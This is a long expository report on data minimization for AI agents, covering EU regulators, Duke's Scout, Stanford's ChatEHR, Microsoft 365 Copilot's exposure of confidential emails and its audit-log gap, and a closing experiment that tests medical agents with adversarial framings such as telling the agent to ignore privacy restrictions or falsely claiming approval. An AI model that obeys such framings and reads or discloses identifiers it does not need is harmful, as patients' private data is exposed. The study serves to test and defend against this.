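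Ireland's Data Protection Commission is influential because it is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies. Its September 2026 report draws on its dealings with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Transparency problems came up in 72% of its supervisory decisions. The regulator insisted that a later explanation cannot make up for failing to inform people beforehand, and it expects more cases involving agents. Most of this work was voluntary consultation before launch and ended in recommendations, so it shows what the regulator asks for rather than how it has ruled.

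The Data Protection Commission went further on December 4, 2026. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) describes talks with several global technology companies about agents that connect to email and direct messages, and calls the scale of the resulting access unprecedented. People who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know that it exists or that it may read their messages. Several companies had planned to train their AI models on data that their agents extracted from private messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator states that such training does not comply with the GDPR.

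Those commitments and the regulator's firm legal conclusion both concern training. The regulator does not decide how many messages an agent may open to answer its user's question. But it describes "significant issues" for third parties and "significant risks" where agents come into contact with health data, and it promises to keep examining agents with other European authorities, so a company can't treat the statement as permission for every use of data other than training.

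The organizations the ICO consulted disagreed about how much information agents should get. Many wanted users to choose in advance which information an agent may access for a specific purpose, and some suggested widening that access once the system had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents more information from the start, because context helps them perform better and personalize their services. The ICO accepts that it is unclear which technical measures will reconcile limited access with these benefits, but it still expects agents' access to follow least privilege, the security principle that a program gets only the access its task requires.

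Other European guidance is mostly about models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted an opinion on personal data in AI models that mainly covers anonymity, legitimate interests and the effects of unlawful training. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the German authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have argued that minimization means more than using less data, and that large datasets may be essential to prevent biased results. That argument helps a developer who needs a representative training set but is of little use for an agent that needs one employee's leave balance.

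In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards. It would also allow some residual health and other sensitive data in these systems if the controller tries to avoid it and removes what it finds. Sick notes that an agent opens in a live HR folder would be hard to classify as residual. The proposal would not abolish purpose limitation or data minimization. Employers should check whether, and in what form, the amendments have become law before relying on them.

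### Whether the law fits agents

Some lawyers think the problem lies with the law. Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that the GDPR assumes a human controller who decides beforehand what data to collect and how to use it. The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) sets out the argument at greater length. An agent told to "map regional market sentiment" decides along the way which sites to visit, so the controller can't know beforehand whether the agent will collect personal data. An agent that starts by counting steps from a fitness tracker may later infer burnout or a heart condition, and it can't stop mid-task to assess compatibility under Article 6(4). On this view, purposes declared in advance risk becoming a legal fiction, and rigid minimization is no longer feasible if society wants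 what agents can do.

The article's diagnosis is more radical than its remedies, which are controls that operate while the agent runs, local processing where feasible, and a stronger position for individuals. IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* reaches a similar practical conclusion from a less radical diagnosis. It argues that the GDPR is not obsolete, but that paper controls and periodic audits are not enough. Beduschi also considers the GDPR an appropriate baseline, and wants it supported by impact assessments, monitoring and the ability to stop an agent.

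The mismatch argument depends on treating an unknown path as an unknown purpose. Nobody can predict every file the HR agent will open, but the manager's purpose was clear from the start. The employer can decide once that sick notes are off limits for leave questions and block them, so the agent doesn't have to make a legal assessment during the task. The AEPD similarly attributes unpredictable behavior to inadequate controls rather than to the nature of agents, although it concedes that control gets harder as systems become more complex.

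The argument is stronger for an agent with an open-ended job, such as "help managers with their teams". According to the *National Law Review* article, some defenders of the current law would let the controller declare a broad operational objective at the outset. That preserves purpose limitation but weakens minimization, because almost any personnel file could be necessary for helping managers. The ICO also warns against such broad purposes. It is better to treat the job as a series of tasks, each with its own purpose, though this brings back some of the planning that agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

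The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-supported think tank, sees no need to replace the law and asks regulators to read "necessary" in context. It argues that minimization limits needless processing and sets no fixed quantity, so a single item can be excessive and a large dataset can be lawful if every part serves the purpose. It warns that a narrow reading could hold back AI. Under its proposed test, an organization would define its purpose and how it will measure success, consider less intrusive alternatives, show that it needs that much data, limit retention and review the result.

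Much of this is hard to dispute, and the test works well for an agent. Eva's employer could run a few hundred leave questions with and without access to sick notes and compare the errors. If the notes don't reduce errors, the agent doesn't need them. If they correct a few balances, the employer can repeat the test with only the dates. Most of the think tank's examples concern training, though, and it acknowledges that a deployed system typically needs less data. One of its formulations would allow more data whenever the benefit outweighs the risk to people. That is hard to reconcile with *Schrems v Meta* and with the think tank's own statement that data must be essential, not merely useful.

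Frischmann and Schneier (2026), in *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, want a stricter rule that lets AI companies collect and use only data strictly necessary for a task the user has specified and authorized. The only exception would be for demonstrably informed consent. They expect companies to use agents for surveillance, as they used social media, and don't trust the market to prevent it. Having to authorize each task creates friction, which they consider an advantage because it stops agents from looking for things to do. They argue that law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on such limits from their vendors, while consumers are told to hand over everything.

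One objection, raised by some of the organizations that the ICO consulted, is that agents can do much less without enough data and tools. The ICO's answer is that organizations need to develop ways of managing access. A rule based on the user's authorization also has a gap, because the user can authorize access to other people's data. Eva's manager, as the user, could specify a task that requires Eva's sick notes, and the owner of a mailbox could specify one that requires other people's messages. The GDPR protects Eva whether or not she gives the instructions, and a stricter rule for agents would have to do the same.

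In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Biega and Finck conclude that systems that personalize, profile and make decisions could use much less data than they do. Research on personalized search had found in 2008 that each additional piece of information about a user improved the results by less than the one before. Later work proposed rules for stopping data collection when the predicted gain becomes too small. Biega and Finck attribute the difficulty of applying the two principles to other causes, including a lack of concrete guidance, the problem of turning a legal standard into a measurement, and weak enforcement.

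Biega and Finck's evidence predates today's agents and concerns large collections of clicks, ratings and searches, where one more item rarely matters, whereas a records search can depend on a single document. They also report that cutting data may reduce accuracy only slightly on average and still affect some people or groups much more than others. For example, an HR agent without access to illness dates might answer 99 out of 100 leave questions correctly but give the wrong balance to the one employee who had been ill on holiday.

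## A hospital chart-search agent: Duke's Scout

Scout, the chart-search agent at Duke University's health system, is one of the few such agents with detailed published usage figures. A clinician types a request about one patient, and Scout searches the chart and writes an answer. Yeh and colleagues, at the Duke institute that built Scout, analyzed its logs and found that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records between September 10, 2025 and August 6, 2026. Most of these users started after July 9, 2026, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts inside its electronic record system, Epic.

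### From a request to a cited answer

Suppose a cardiologist wants to know whether a new diuretic has lowered a patient's potassium. They open the chart, start Scout and can limit the search by date, encounter (a visit or hospital stay) or type of note. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. A language model called the orchestrator reads the request and plans the search. If the notes alone can answer it, a note agent retrieves them, picks out the relevant passages and writes the answer. For the diuretic question, the orchestrator would call on subagents, each handling one kind of data. One would find the date of the drug order, and another would then look for potassium results around that date.

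The laboratory subagent chooses a filter based on the wording of the request, so Scout can search narrowly. But Scout also fetches chart data as soon as a user asks about a patient, to shorten the wait. The application may therefore copy more of the chart than its models read, and limiting the models' context would not reduce what the application copies.

Each subagent keeps the identifier of every item it accesses and passes it to the final answer. Scout attaches a citation to each claim, and clicking the citation opens an "evidence card" with the source passage or value. The cardiologist can check "3.4 mmol/L" against the laboratory entry in seconds. The cards cover only what supports the answer, so if the note agent also read a psychiatric note and used nothing from it, no card would show this. Since the subagents already track identifiers, Duke could presumably record everything they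 open.

### How much text a task consumes

Yeh and colleagues measure the size of a task in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process (an English word is usually one or two). They call the fifth of users who ran the most tasks per active day "power users". The median power user consumed 0.63 million tokens per task, compared with 0.39 million for the median among other users. The middle half of those other users ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 million. The total of 90.0 billion tokens averages about 1.2 million for each task with a recorded count, so a minority of very large searches must account for much of the volume.

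In 21.8% of tasks, the user wanted a direct answer to a question such as "is patient on immunotherapy?" Such answers can be short. A potassium result with its unit and date takes up a few dozen tokens at most. Yeh and colleagues do not break down tokens by type of request, so comparing that with the median of 0.39 million tokens doesn't establish that Scout reads thousands of times more than it needs. Simple lookups may have used far less than the median. A short answer can also require wide reading, as when a user asks whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. In another 40.5% of tasks, the user asked for a narrative summary or timeline, which may require a large part of the chart.

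The researchers tried to measure the scope of requests directly by having a language model sort prompts into four levels: a single fact, one clinical problem, several problems, and a review of the whole chart. A physician found the labels too unreliable to interpret, so the researchers published no figures. Even reliable labels would have described only the range of topics, because the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the date range and the number of source notes. The best substitute is an earlier classification by Gao and colleagues of 6,641 requests from Scout's pilot. In that classification, 54% of requests were for broad chart review and summarization and 31% were for quick information retrieval, with some requests in both groups.

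Token counts are also a poor measure of how many records an agent read. They set an upper limit on the chart text that reached the models, but probably a loose one, because a model processes its whole context again at every call. An agent that loads 40,000 tokens of notes and makes ten calls with them in context can use 400,000 tokens without opening another document. Instructions, plans and drafts add to the count too. Data that Scout fetched but never showed to a model is not counted. Token counts also don't reflect sensitivity, since an HIV result is more sensitive than a routine note about a sore knee but much shorter.

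### From all time to two years

The time window better shows how widely Scout searched. Until spring 2026, users could choose a shortcut that covered the patient's entire history. Duke phased it out between May and July in favor of a two-year window. The all-time window accounted for 31.7% of tasks in May, 16.4% in June and none after that.

The median task cost $1.51 with the all-time window (mean $3.70) and $0.13 with a 30-day window (mean $0.49). Yeh and colleagues do not give separate costs for the two-year window. Model providers charge by the token, so the nearly twelvefold difference in the medians suggests the wider searches processed much more text. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because users who want a patient's whole cancer history will choose a long window and ask for a long answer.

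Duke made the change to save money. Senior leaders had encouraged lower operating costs, and the team wanted users to choose the scope of a search deliberately. The change narrowed only the convenient option, and users can still search the whole history by entering the dates themselves. A template in the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* describes records going back up to twelve years.

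That still matters for minimization. When users could search everything with one click, they did so in nearly a third of tasks, and probably not all of those tasks needed it. What HHS considers reasonable efforts depends partly on what is practical, and Duke has shown that a large hospital system can narrow a search option for all its users. Nobody has reported whether the answers got worse. Yeh and colleagues did not retest answer quality after the change, although running the same requests with both windows would have been a direct test of how much history a task needs.

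### Limits on patients, memory and users

Each Scout task is confined to one patient's chart, so the agent cannot open the record of someone with a similar name or search the whole hospital for a rare diagnosis. Users can still run the same search on many patients, one chart at a time. In 43.9% of research tasks, the user entered a prompt that was also entered, word for word, in at least one other patient's chart. The limit may not last, because the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Meet Scout* lists "panel analysis", which would apply Scout to groups of patients, as coming soon.

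During the study, Scout kept no memory between tasks. A psychiatric note it read on Monday could not influence a referral letter on Friday unless Scout opened the note again. But every follow-up question starts a new search, so Scout may read the same pages several times in an afternoon.

Duke also restricts who can use Scout. The July expansion covered physicians, residents, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, dentists and a few other professions, and required them to take a course of about 11 minutes. It left out registered nurses, although 148 of them appear in the logs because they had joined earlier. These rules reduce the number of people who can start a search but don't limit how much of a chart each search covers.

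### What the security review examined

Duke's Health Information Security Office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026. Its testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. They also found that the original standalone version of Scout relied on Epic to determine which patients' charts a user was authorized to see, and did not enforce access to individual records itself. Relying on Epic keeps one set of access rules for people and software, but it protects patients only if every request goes through Epic's check. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke resolved the finding before the wider rollout, but they do not describe the fix.

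The reviewers also wanted audit records that could be verified independently, so Duke began sending Scout's prompts and responses to Splunk, a separate system for storing and searching logs. Otherwise, the team that runs Scout could also have controlled the evidence of what Scout did. Prompts and responses show what a user asked and what Scout disclosed, but they may not show which notes Scout read and left out. A later section covers what a log should contain.

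The review asked whether protected information could leave Duke or cross between patients, and whether someone could get the model to produce harmful content. Those are sensible priorities, but an agent could pass all of these tests and still read far too much of the right patient's chart.

Scout uses OpenAI models that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under an agreement that the provider will retain no data. The agreement does not reduce how much chart text Scout sends.

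### What people used Scout for

HIPAA's requirements depend on a task's purpose, and most of Scout's tasks were for patient care. Yeh and colleagues had a language model infer the purpose from each prompt.

| Purpose | Tasks | Share | What HIPAA usually requires for reading the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct clinical care | 74,437 | 92.5% | A role policy for treating clinicians |
| Research or registry | 1,714 | 2.1% | Patient authorization, a waiver, or the conditions for preparing a study |
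| Administration or operations | 899 | 1.1% | A role policy that covers this work |
| Quality, safety or compliance | 838 | 1.0% | A role policy that covers this work |
| Education | 117 | 0.1% | A role policy that covers training |
| Not clear from the prompt | 2,460 | 3.1% | Depends on the actual purpose |

The share of requests classified as care is probably too high, because the classifier assigned requests about a particular patient to care unless the prompt stated another purpose. A researcher who typed "summarize the patients surgical history" would count as a treating clinician. The study team had a physician check the categories but did not estimate the classifier's accuracy.

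Even the care tasks need a role policy for reading Duke's own charts, but that policy can be broad. The roughly 3,450 research, administrative and quality tasks are harder to fit under it, and they can't be identified from the user's role. Residents and fellows did research in 6.2% of their tasks, and registered nurses did quality or safety work in 8.5% of theirs. A resident might use the same account to treat a patient and, an hour later, to screen that patient for a trial. Gao and colleagues describe Scout's search filters as covering dates, encounters and note types, but not purpose.

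These tasks may also be the easiest to restrict. Users asked for a table, form or other structured output in 92.7% of research tasks and 77.8% of quality tasks, so they often knew which fields they wanted before the search began. In one transplant prompt, the user named the microbiology results to check and limited them to dates before the operation. Duke could turn such a list into a search filter that prevents the agent from opening anything else.

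Scout already has a place to store such a filter. Users can save a prompt as a "SmartTask", and by August 2026 they had run 752 SmartTasks a total of 15,322 times. Before a SmartTask is shared beyond its author, a local team must evaluate its accuracy, completeness and relevance, and a safety assessment follows at the next stage. All of these criteria apply to the output. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation does ask teams to "right-size" the volume of source data for a task, but it does so as part of a cost-benefit analysis.

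### What clinicians gain

The best evidence for Scout's benefits is the crossover trial that Gao and colleagues ran in late 2025. Twenty clinicians and other clinical staff in seven specialties each worked through ten patient cases, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. The order was random. Senior physicians then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them.

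| Measure | Record system alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 |

Scout cut the time per case by 37.6%, or more than three minutes, and made the results more complete. Accuracy and relevance met the trial's standard for being no worse, and the differences in them were too small to distinguish from chance. The time saved is a real benefit for a clinician with a full schedule, and more complete results could matter to patients.

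The trial supports using Scout, but it can't show how widely Scout should search, because it did not compare narrow searches with broad ones. Its tasks also called for broad searches. For example, participants prepared cancer cases for a tumor board or filled in a chest-pain template that covered symptoms, family history, past tests and seven or more classes of drugs. None of the tasks was a single lookup, so a hospital can't use these results to justify opening two years of notes to find one potassium value.

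Gao and colleagues also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found six that the cited sources did not properly support. One recurring error was relying on outdated information when a newer document contradicted it. A narrower search might prevent some of these errors by leaving out old notes, but it could cause others if it missed the newer document.

### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford Medicine built a similar tool, ChatEHR, which Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. It can give a language model a patient's entire timeline, up to 20 million tokens. If the text is too long for the model, the software splits it up, processes the parts in parallel and combines the results. "We do not limit the interaction by encounter, data type, or timeframe," they write, though users do select the data sources and time range before they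 start. The model doesn't choose its own searches, so this chat tool is closer to loading the full chart than to an agent such as Scout.

Many ChatEHR users include a wide range of data when they can choose what to search. A third of sessions used every available type of data, and more than half included records from outside organizations. About 65% of queries involved 120,000 tokens or more. In the first three months after its launch in September 2025, the tool processed over 19 billion tokens in 23,000 sessions, or about 0.8 million per session. Scout's average per task is somewhat higher, although its agent can search selectively. The two averages are not directly comparable, because a ChatEHR session may include several questions and Scout's models may process the same note many times.

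Shah and colleagues also give a good argument for broad searches. A pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without reaching a specific diagnosis. ChatEHR then found an earlier diagnosis of a rare carcinoma in records from outside Stanford, which led to a definitive answer. A search limited to Stanford's own pathology reports would have missed it, and nobody could have known beforehand that the outside record mattered.

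To control access, ChatEHR takes the user's credentials and the current patient from the record system, and it sends all language model calls through one gateway that handles authorization and logging, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). But Stanford also runs seven automations on the platform that apply fixed prompts to sets of patients rather than one patient at a time. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* attributes 60% of usage to the programming interfaces that run automated work and 40% to the chat tool.

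One automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care. At least 560 people therefore have their charts read without being flagged as possibly eligible. Another automation reviews billing accounts, which the treatment exception does not cover. Stanford can at least decide in advance what an automation reads from each chart, because the prompt and the data elements are fixed. For instance, a pilot that summarized patients' histories before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic used one year of notes.

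## A workplace assistant with its user's permissions: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft sells for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Duke's Scout searches one patient's chart at a time, but Copilot can draw on any email, file, chat or calendar entry that its user has permission to open, including files the user has forgotten or never knew about.

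### How Copilot finds material

According to Microsoft's documentation, when a user types a request, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the layer that connects an organization's mail, files, chats and calendars, and adds what it finds to the request. It sends the expanded request to a language model, processes the reply and shows the answer. This basic form of Copilot is therefore closer to retrieval-augmented generation than to an agent, but agents on the same platform can reach the same mailboxes and documents.

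The search matches meanings as well as keywords. Microsoft's software converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". One index covers text files on the organization's SharePoint sites, where teams keep shared documents. A personal index covers the user's mailbox and the documents they wrote, commented on or are mentioned in. Administrators can exclude individual sites but can't switch the indexing off.

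Copilot returns only items that the signed-in user already has permission to open. This is sound access control, since nobody gains access to a file by asking Copilot about it. But the permission check doesn't depend on why the user is asking or why the organization keeps the file.

### A grievance letter in an open folder

Suppose a company is replacing its customer database, and a manager asks Copilot why the project is late. In 2021 an engineer, Jonas, wrote to HR that he had gone on sick leave because his team leader had bullied him. An HR assistant saved the letter on the project's site, in a folder that every employee could open. Nobody noticed for five years because they had no reason to look there.

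Copilot finds the letter because it mentions the project, missed deadlines and a conflict in the team. The manager has the same access to the folder as everyone else, so the letter passes the permission check. Copilot's answer lists two technical problems and adds that a team member accused the leader of bullying and fell ill.

The manager needed only the project plan and the latest status reports. The letter had been accessible since 2021, but until now no one had read or disclosed it. The company has also used the letter for a different purpose under the GDPR, because it collected the letter to handle a complaint and used it to explain a delay. The two purposes are weakly linked, and the letter contains health data.

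The open folder is only part of the problem. If HR had shared the letter only with this manager, who has to decide on the complaint, the permissions would be exactly right, but the question about the delay could still bring up the letter. This can happen because a permission belongs to a person and may last for years, while the purpose can change with every question.

According to Microsoft, creating an organization-wide link to a file does not by itself put the file in the shared index, and the file enters a user's personal index only after that user clicks the link. Files in open folders and sites are therefore a bigger problem than files shared through links that nobody has followed.

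The University of Oslo made a similar mistake with job applicants' CVs and a hiring committee's assessments, which all of its employees could open. It argued that staff would have had to search for the files or come across them by chance. In *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, accepts that such arguments normally carry some weight when judging whether a breach affected anyone, but says they carry less in an organization that uses Copilot, because it easily retrieves information from obscure places. Datatilsynet adds that breaches of this kind are very common.

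Obscurity was never a proper safeguard, and Copilot only exposes mistakes that the organization should have corrected anyway. An administrator might be glad to learn about the folder, but Jonas is harmed when the organization finds out through Copilot.

### The NTNU project

Datatilsynet's report came out of a project with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which tested Copilot in spring 2024. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, the university's own report from June (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024), concluded that Copilot processes enormous amounts of personal data in new and uncontrolled ways. Both reports call Copilot a "clone" of its user, with the same access and rights.

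Like the AEPD, Datatilsynet does not accept the use of such a tool as a purpose in itself, and it considers "helping users with their tasks" too vague. In practice, each user sets the purpose with each prompt, and Copilot selects what seems relevant from everything that user can open. In one of Datatilsynet's examples, an employee uses Copilot to check whether an emailed application to a master's program is complete. The task requires only the data in that email, but Copilot may also search other emails, chats and documents. It may then model its reply on answers to earlier applicants, which would mean using their data to process someone else's application.

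Datatilsynet considers data minimization perhaps one of the hardest duties to meet with Copilot. NTNU could exclude some sources, such as Teams chats, but not a user's mailbox, and Datatilsynet urged Microsoft to make that possible. It also suggested that users write prompts that narrow the search, although it was unsure whether this would fully satisfy the principle. Skipenes and colleagues call measures that depend on users' behavior "utopian" in an organization with more than 70,000 users.

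Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organizations can use Copilot, but "not for everyone and not for everything". It recommended starting with selected roles and suitable tasks, and assessing the privacy risks of each task or group of similar tasks. NTNU had assessed the product as a whole, and Datatilsynet said this did not meet the GDPR's requirements for an impact assessment. For some needs, a chatbot limited to a few carefully chosen sources might be better.

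According to Datatilsynet, Microsoft holds that customers must first put their own data management in order. Microsoft still assigns this work to the customer's administrators. That is fair when HR has left a folder open, but better data management cannot make permissions depend on the purpose of each question.

NTNU decided not to introduce Copilot across the university. Since March 19, 2026, employees have been able to use the related Copilot Chat only in Teams, while the university assesses new functions in Outlook. On its guidance page, *Copilot*, NTNU also tells users not to process student or employee cases with the tool.

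Dutch assessments have become more favorable. In May 2026, Microsoft's Jet de Ranitz reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a Dutch government purchasing office and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, considered four earlier high risks mitigated or reduced. Privacy Company, which worked on the assessment, describes two remaining "amber lights" and leaves each institution to decide which tasks it can allow. These assessments are for customers and are not rulings by a regulator. They can also take a lot of work, and the one by Denmark's state IT agency, Statens It (2026), runs to 245 pages.

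### What the remedies leave open

A company that wants to keep Jonas's letter out of Copilot's answers has four main options. Only the first also stops the manager from opening the letter.

| Remedy | Can the manager still open the letter? | Can Copilot use its text? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the folder to everyone outside HR | No | No |
| Apply a label with encryption that allows viewing but not copying | Yes | No, but it can link to the letter |
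| Add a data loss prevention rule for the letter's label | Yes | No, but it can link to the letter |
| Hide the site from organization-wide search | Yes, by going to the folder | Not through a general search, but possibly if the manager has the letter open |

Restricting access to the folder is the best remedy for oversharing because it corrects the mistake for both people and software. Microsoft offers reports that identify widely shared sites, and a policy that limits a site to one group and overrides older permissions and links. But restricting access doesn't help when the manager needs the letter for another task.

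Sensitivity labels classify a file, for example as "Confidential", and can also encrypt it. If a label doesn't encrypt the file, Copilot can still use the text unless a separate rule blocks it. According to Microsoft, files don't inherit the label of their site, so somebody has to label the letter itself. Someone who leaves a letter in an open folder may well have forgotten to label it. Copilot also doesn't recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.

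Data loss prevention (DLP) rules can stop Copilot from summarizing files with a given label, so they depend on the same labeling. Copilot can still link to a blocked file, and the file name alone can reveal sensitive information, as in "Bullying complaint, Jonas". Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, can summarize files that a DLP rule blocks for Copilot. It checks only the permissions of the person asking, so it may describe a file to colleagues in the channel who can't open it. In tests from May 2026, Microsoft found that other AI tools did not apply its DLP rules when they read the same SharePoint files, though it has a commercial interest in that result.

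The options for restricting which sites Copilot searches changed in 2026. Restricted SharePoint Search limits searches to an approved list of up to 100 sites, although users can still get results from files they own or have opened before (Microsoft, *Restricted SharePoint Search*). The feature will stop working on January 31, 2027. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that restricted content may then become discoverable, because Microsoft will not transfer customers' settings to the replacement. Some customers may also need another license for the replacement, according to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

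With the replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, administrators instead mark the sites they want to hide. Until the summer of 2026, a hidden file could still turn up if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced on July 14 that it would close this gap, and *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), an article for administrators, reported in August that the change was being deployed. The gap was more serious for purpose limitation than the article's term "corner case" suggests, because a manager who had just read Jonas's letter to decide on his complaint might see it again in an answer about the project.

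According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the feature does not cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and changes to a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to take effect. It also warns that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers less accurate. A hidden site disappears from general searches whatever their purpose, so HR staff can't use such a search to work on the complaint either. A later section covers search filters that take the purpose into account.

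### The confidential emails of early 2026

Copilot summarized emails marked as confidential even at companies that had set up labels and DLP rules correctly. Customers began reporting the problem on January 21, 2026. In a notice quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, Microsoft confirmed that this happened "even though these email messages have a sensitivity label applied" and even where a DLP rule was in place.

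A coding error had let Copilot pick up labeled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Microsoft's February 3 advisory, described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent message may include incoming emails from the same thread. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10.

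Microsoft replied that nobody had seen information they weren't authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That is plausible, because the messages were in users' own mailboxes. But the customers had added a rule because they did not consider permission enough. Suppose an HR officer drafts a confidential reply to Jonas and then has Copilot summarize the week's work for a staff newsletter. The officer is allowed to read the draft, but the summary could reveal its contents to newsletter readers who are not.

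A broken filter can also be hard to notice. A specialist writing for Office 365 for IT Pros didn't realize that the fault had affected their own organization until a reader's comment pointed it out. They then tested the repaired rule with a labeled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. A company could run the same test every week with a planted email, which would be more reliable than checking that the rule is switched on.

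The test also shows that Copilot can reveal sensitive information even when the rule works. It withheld the content but confirmed that a confidential email on the subject existed. If the subject is a grievance, that confirmation may be enough to tell a curious colleague about it.

### The gap in the audit log

Microsoft tells customers they can use audit logs to identify which items Copilot accessed. In August 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of Pistachio, revealed that Copilot could use a file's contents in an answer without the audit record naming the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) judged that this undermined the credibility of the audit system. Korman found the flaw by chance, but a malicious employee could have used it to hide access to sensitive files, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log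 failures*.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*. Microsoft told Korman that it would not notify customers, so Korman published the finding. Otherwise, a company investigating events from that summer might have treated a record with no file name as evidence that Copilot had opened no file. If Copilot had read Jonas's letter in this way and left it out of the answer, neither the answer nor the log would have shown that it had done so. A later section covers what incomplete logs mean for an auditor.

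Similar problems later appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for about four weeks in August and September 2025, the tool failed to log certain administrative actions, including some related to sharing and logging. Microsoft had fixed this by October 5, but in March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again missing from some logs. Customers therefore need to keep testing logs after a vendor fixes them.

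Even a complete audit log would not show why Copilot opened the letter because, according to Microsoft, the log records the search but not the prompt or the answer. Administrators have to look those up with other tools. Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, considers it likely that a stored history of prompts and answers counts as monitoring employees. Norwegian rules prohibit such monitoring unless its purpose is to run the network or to deal with security breaches. But Datatilsynet also wants employers to check how staff use Copilot, because employers can't fully control the prompts in advance. An employer that reads prompts to enforce purpose limitation therefore needs a lawful purpose for reading them.

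## An experiment on medical agents that read identifiers they do not need

Usage logs from a tool such as Scout show how much text an agent processed, but not how much of it the task needed. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew in advance what the task needed. They gave medical agents clinical questions that don't depend on who the patient is and recorded whether the agents looked up the patient's identity anyway.

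### Fake patients, three tools and nine tasks

The study uses 100 synthetic patients, each with a history of diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. The researchers replaced each patient's name, Social Security number and other direct identifiers with traceable fake values, called canaries, and kept a list of them. A text search would then find any canary that appeared in an answer.

The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results, without identifiers or dates. The third, the identifier tool, returned ten kinds of data in a single call: name, date of birth, Social Security number, medical record number, phone number, address, email address, insurance number, license number, and passport number. In the description given to the model, this tool was restricted to tasks that explicitly required such information.

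Five tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, assessing cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. Four others needed them because the agent had to verify contact details, a date of birth or an insurance membership, or look up a record number.

The researchers tested four versions of the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The plain version added no restriction beyond the one in the tool's description. A stricter version told the agent not to access direct identifiers unless strictly necessary, and the strictest was an institutional policy based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. The adversarial version told the agent to gather everything it could with every tool, and the researchers treated it separately as a worst case.

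They also framed the requests in seven ways, listed here from the fewest unneeded reads to the most.

| Framing | What the user adds to the task |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing |
| Authority | Claims to be a senior medical auditor |
| Format | Demands output in the FHIR data format |
| Urgency | Invokes an emergency protocol |
| Override | Tells the agent to ignore privacy and tool restrictions |
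| Full record | Tells the agent to retrieve the full chart first |
| Claimed approval | Says, without evidence, that all tool calls have approval |

The five tasks that don't require identifiers were tested with 100 patients, seven framings and four system prompts, which makes 14,000 trials. The other four tasks add 8,000, because the researchers left out the override and claimed-approval framings for tasks that require reading identifiers. They ran all 22,000 trials five times on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, with different wordings of the framings, and once on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 because of cost. The total across the five models was 374,000 trials.

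### Separating the read from the answer

Each trial had two phases. In the first, the model received its instructions and the request, and decided which tools to call. In the second, it received the results of those calls and wrote its answer, but could not call more tools. By linking the two phases, the researchers could tell whether the model had read the identifiers and whether any of them had reached the user.

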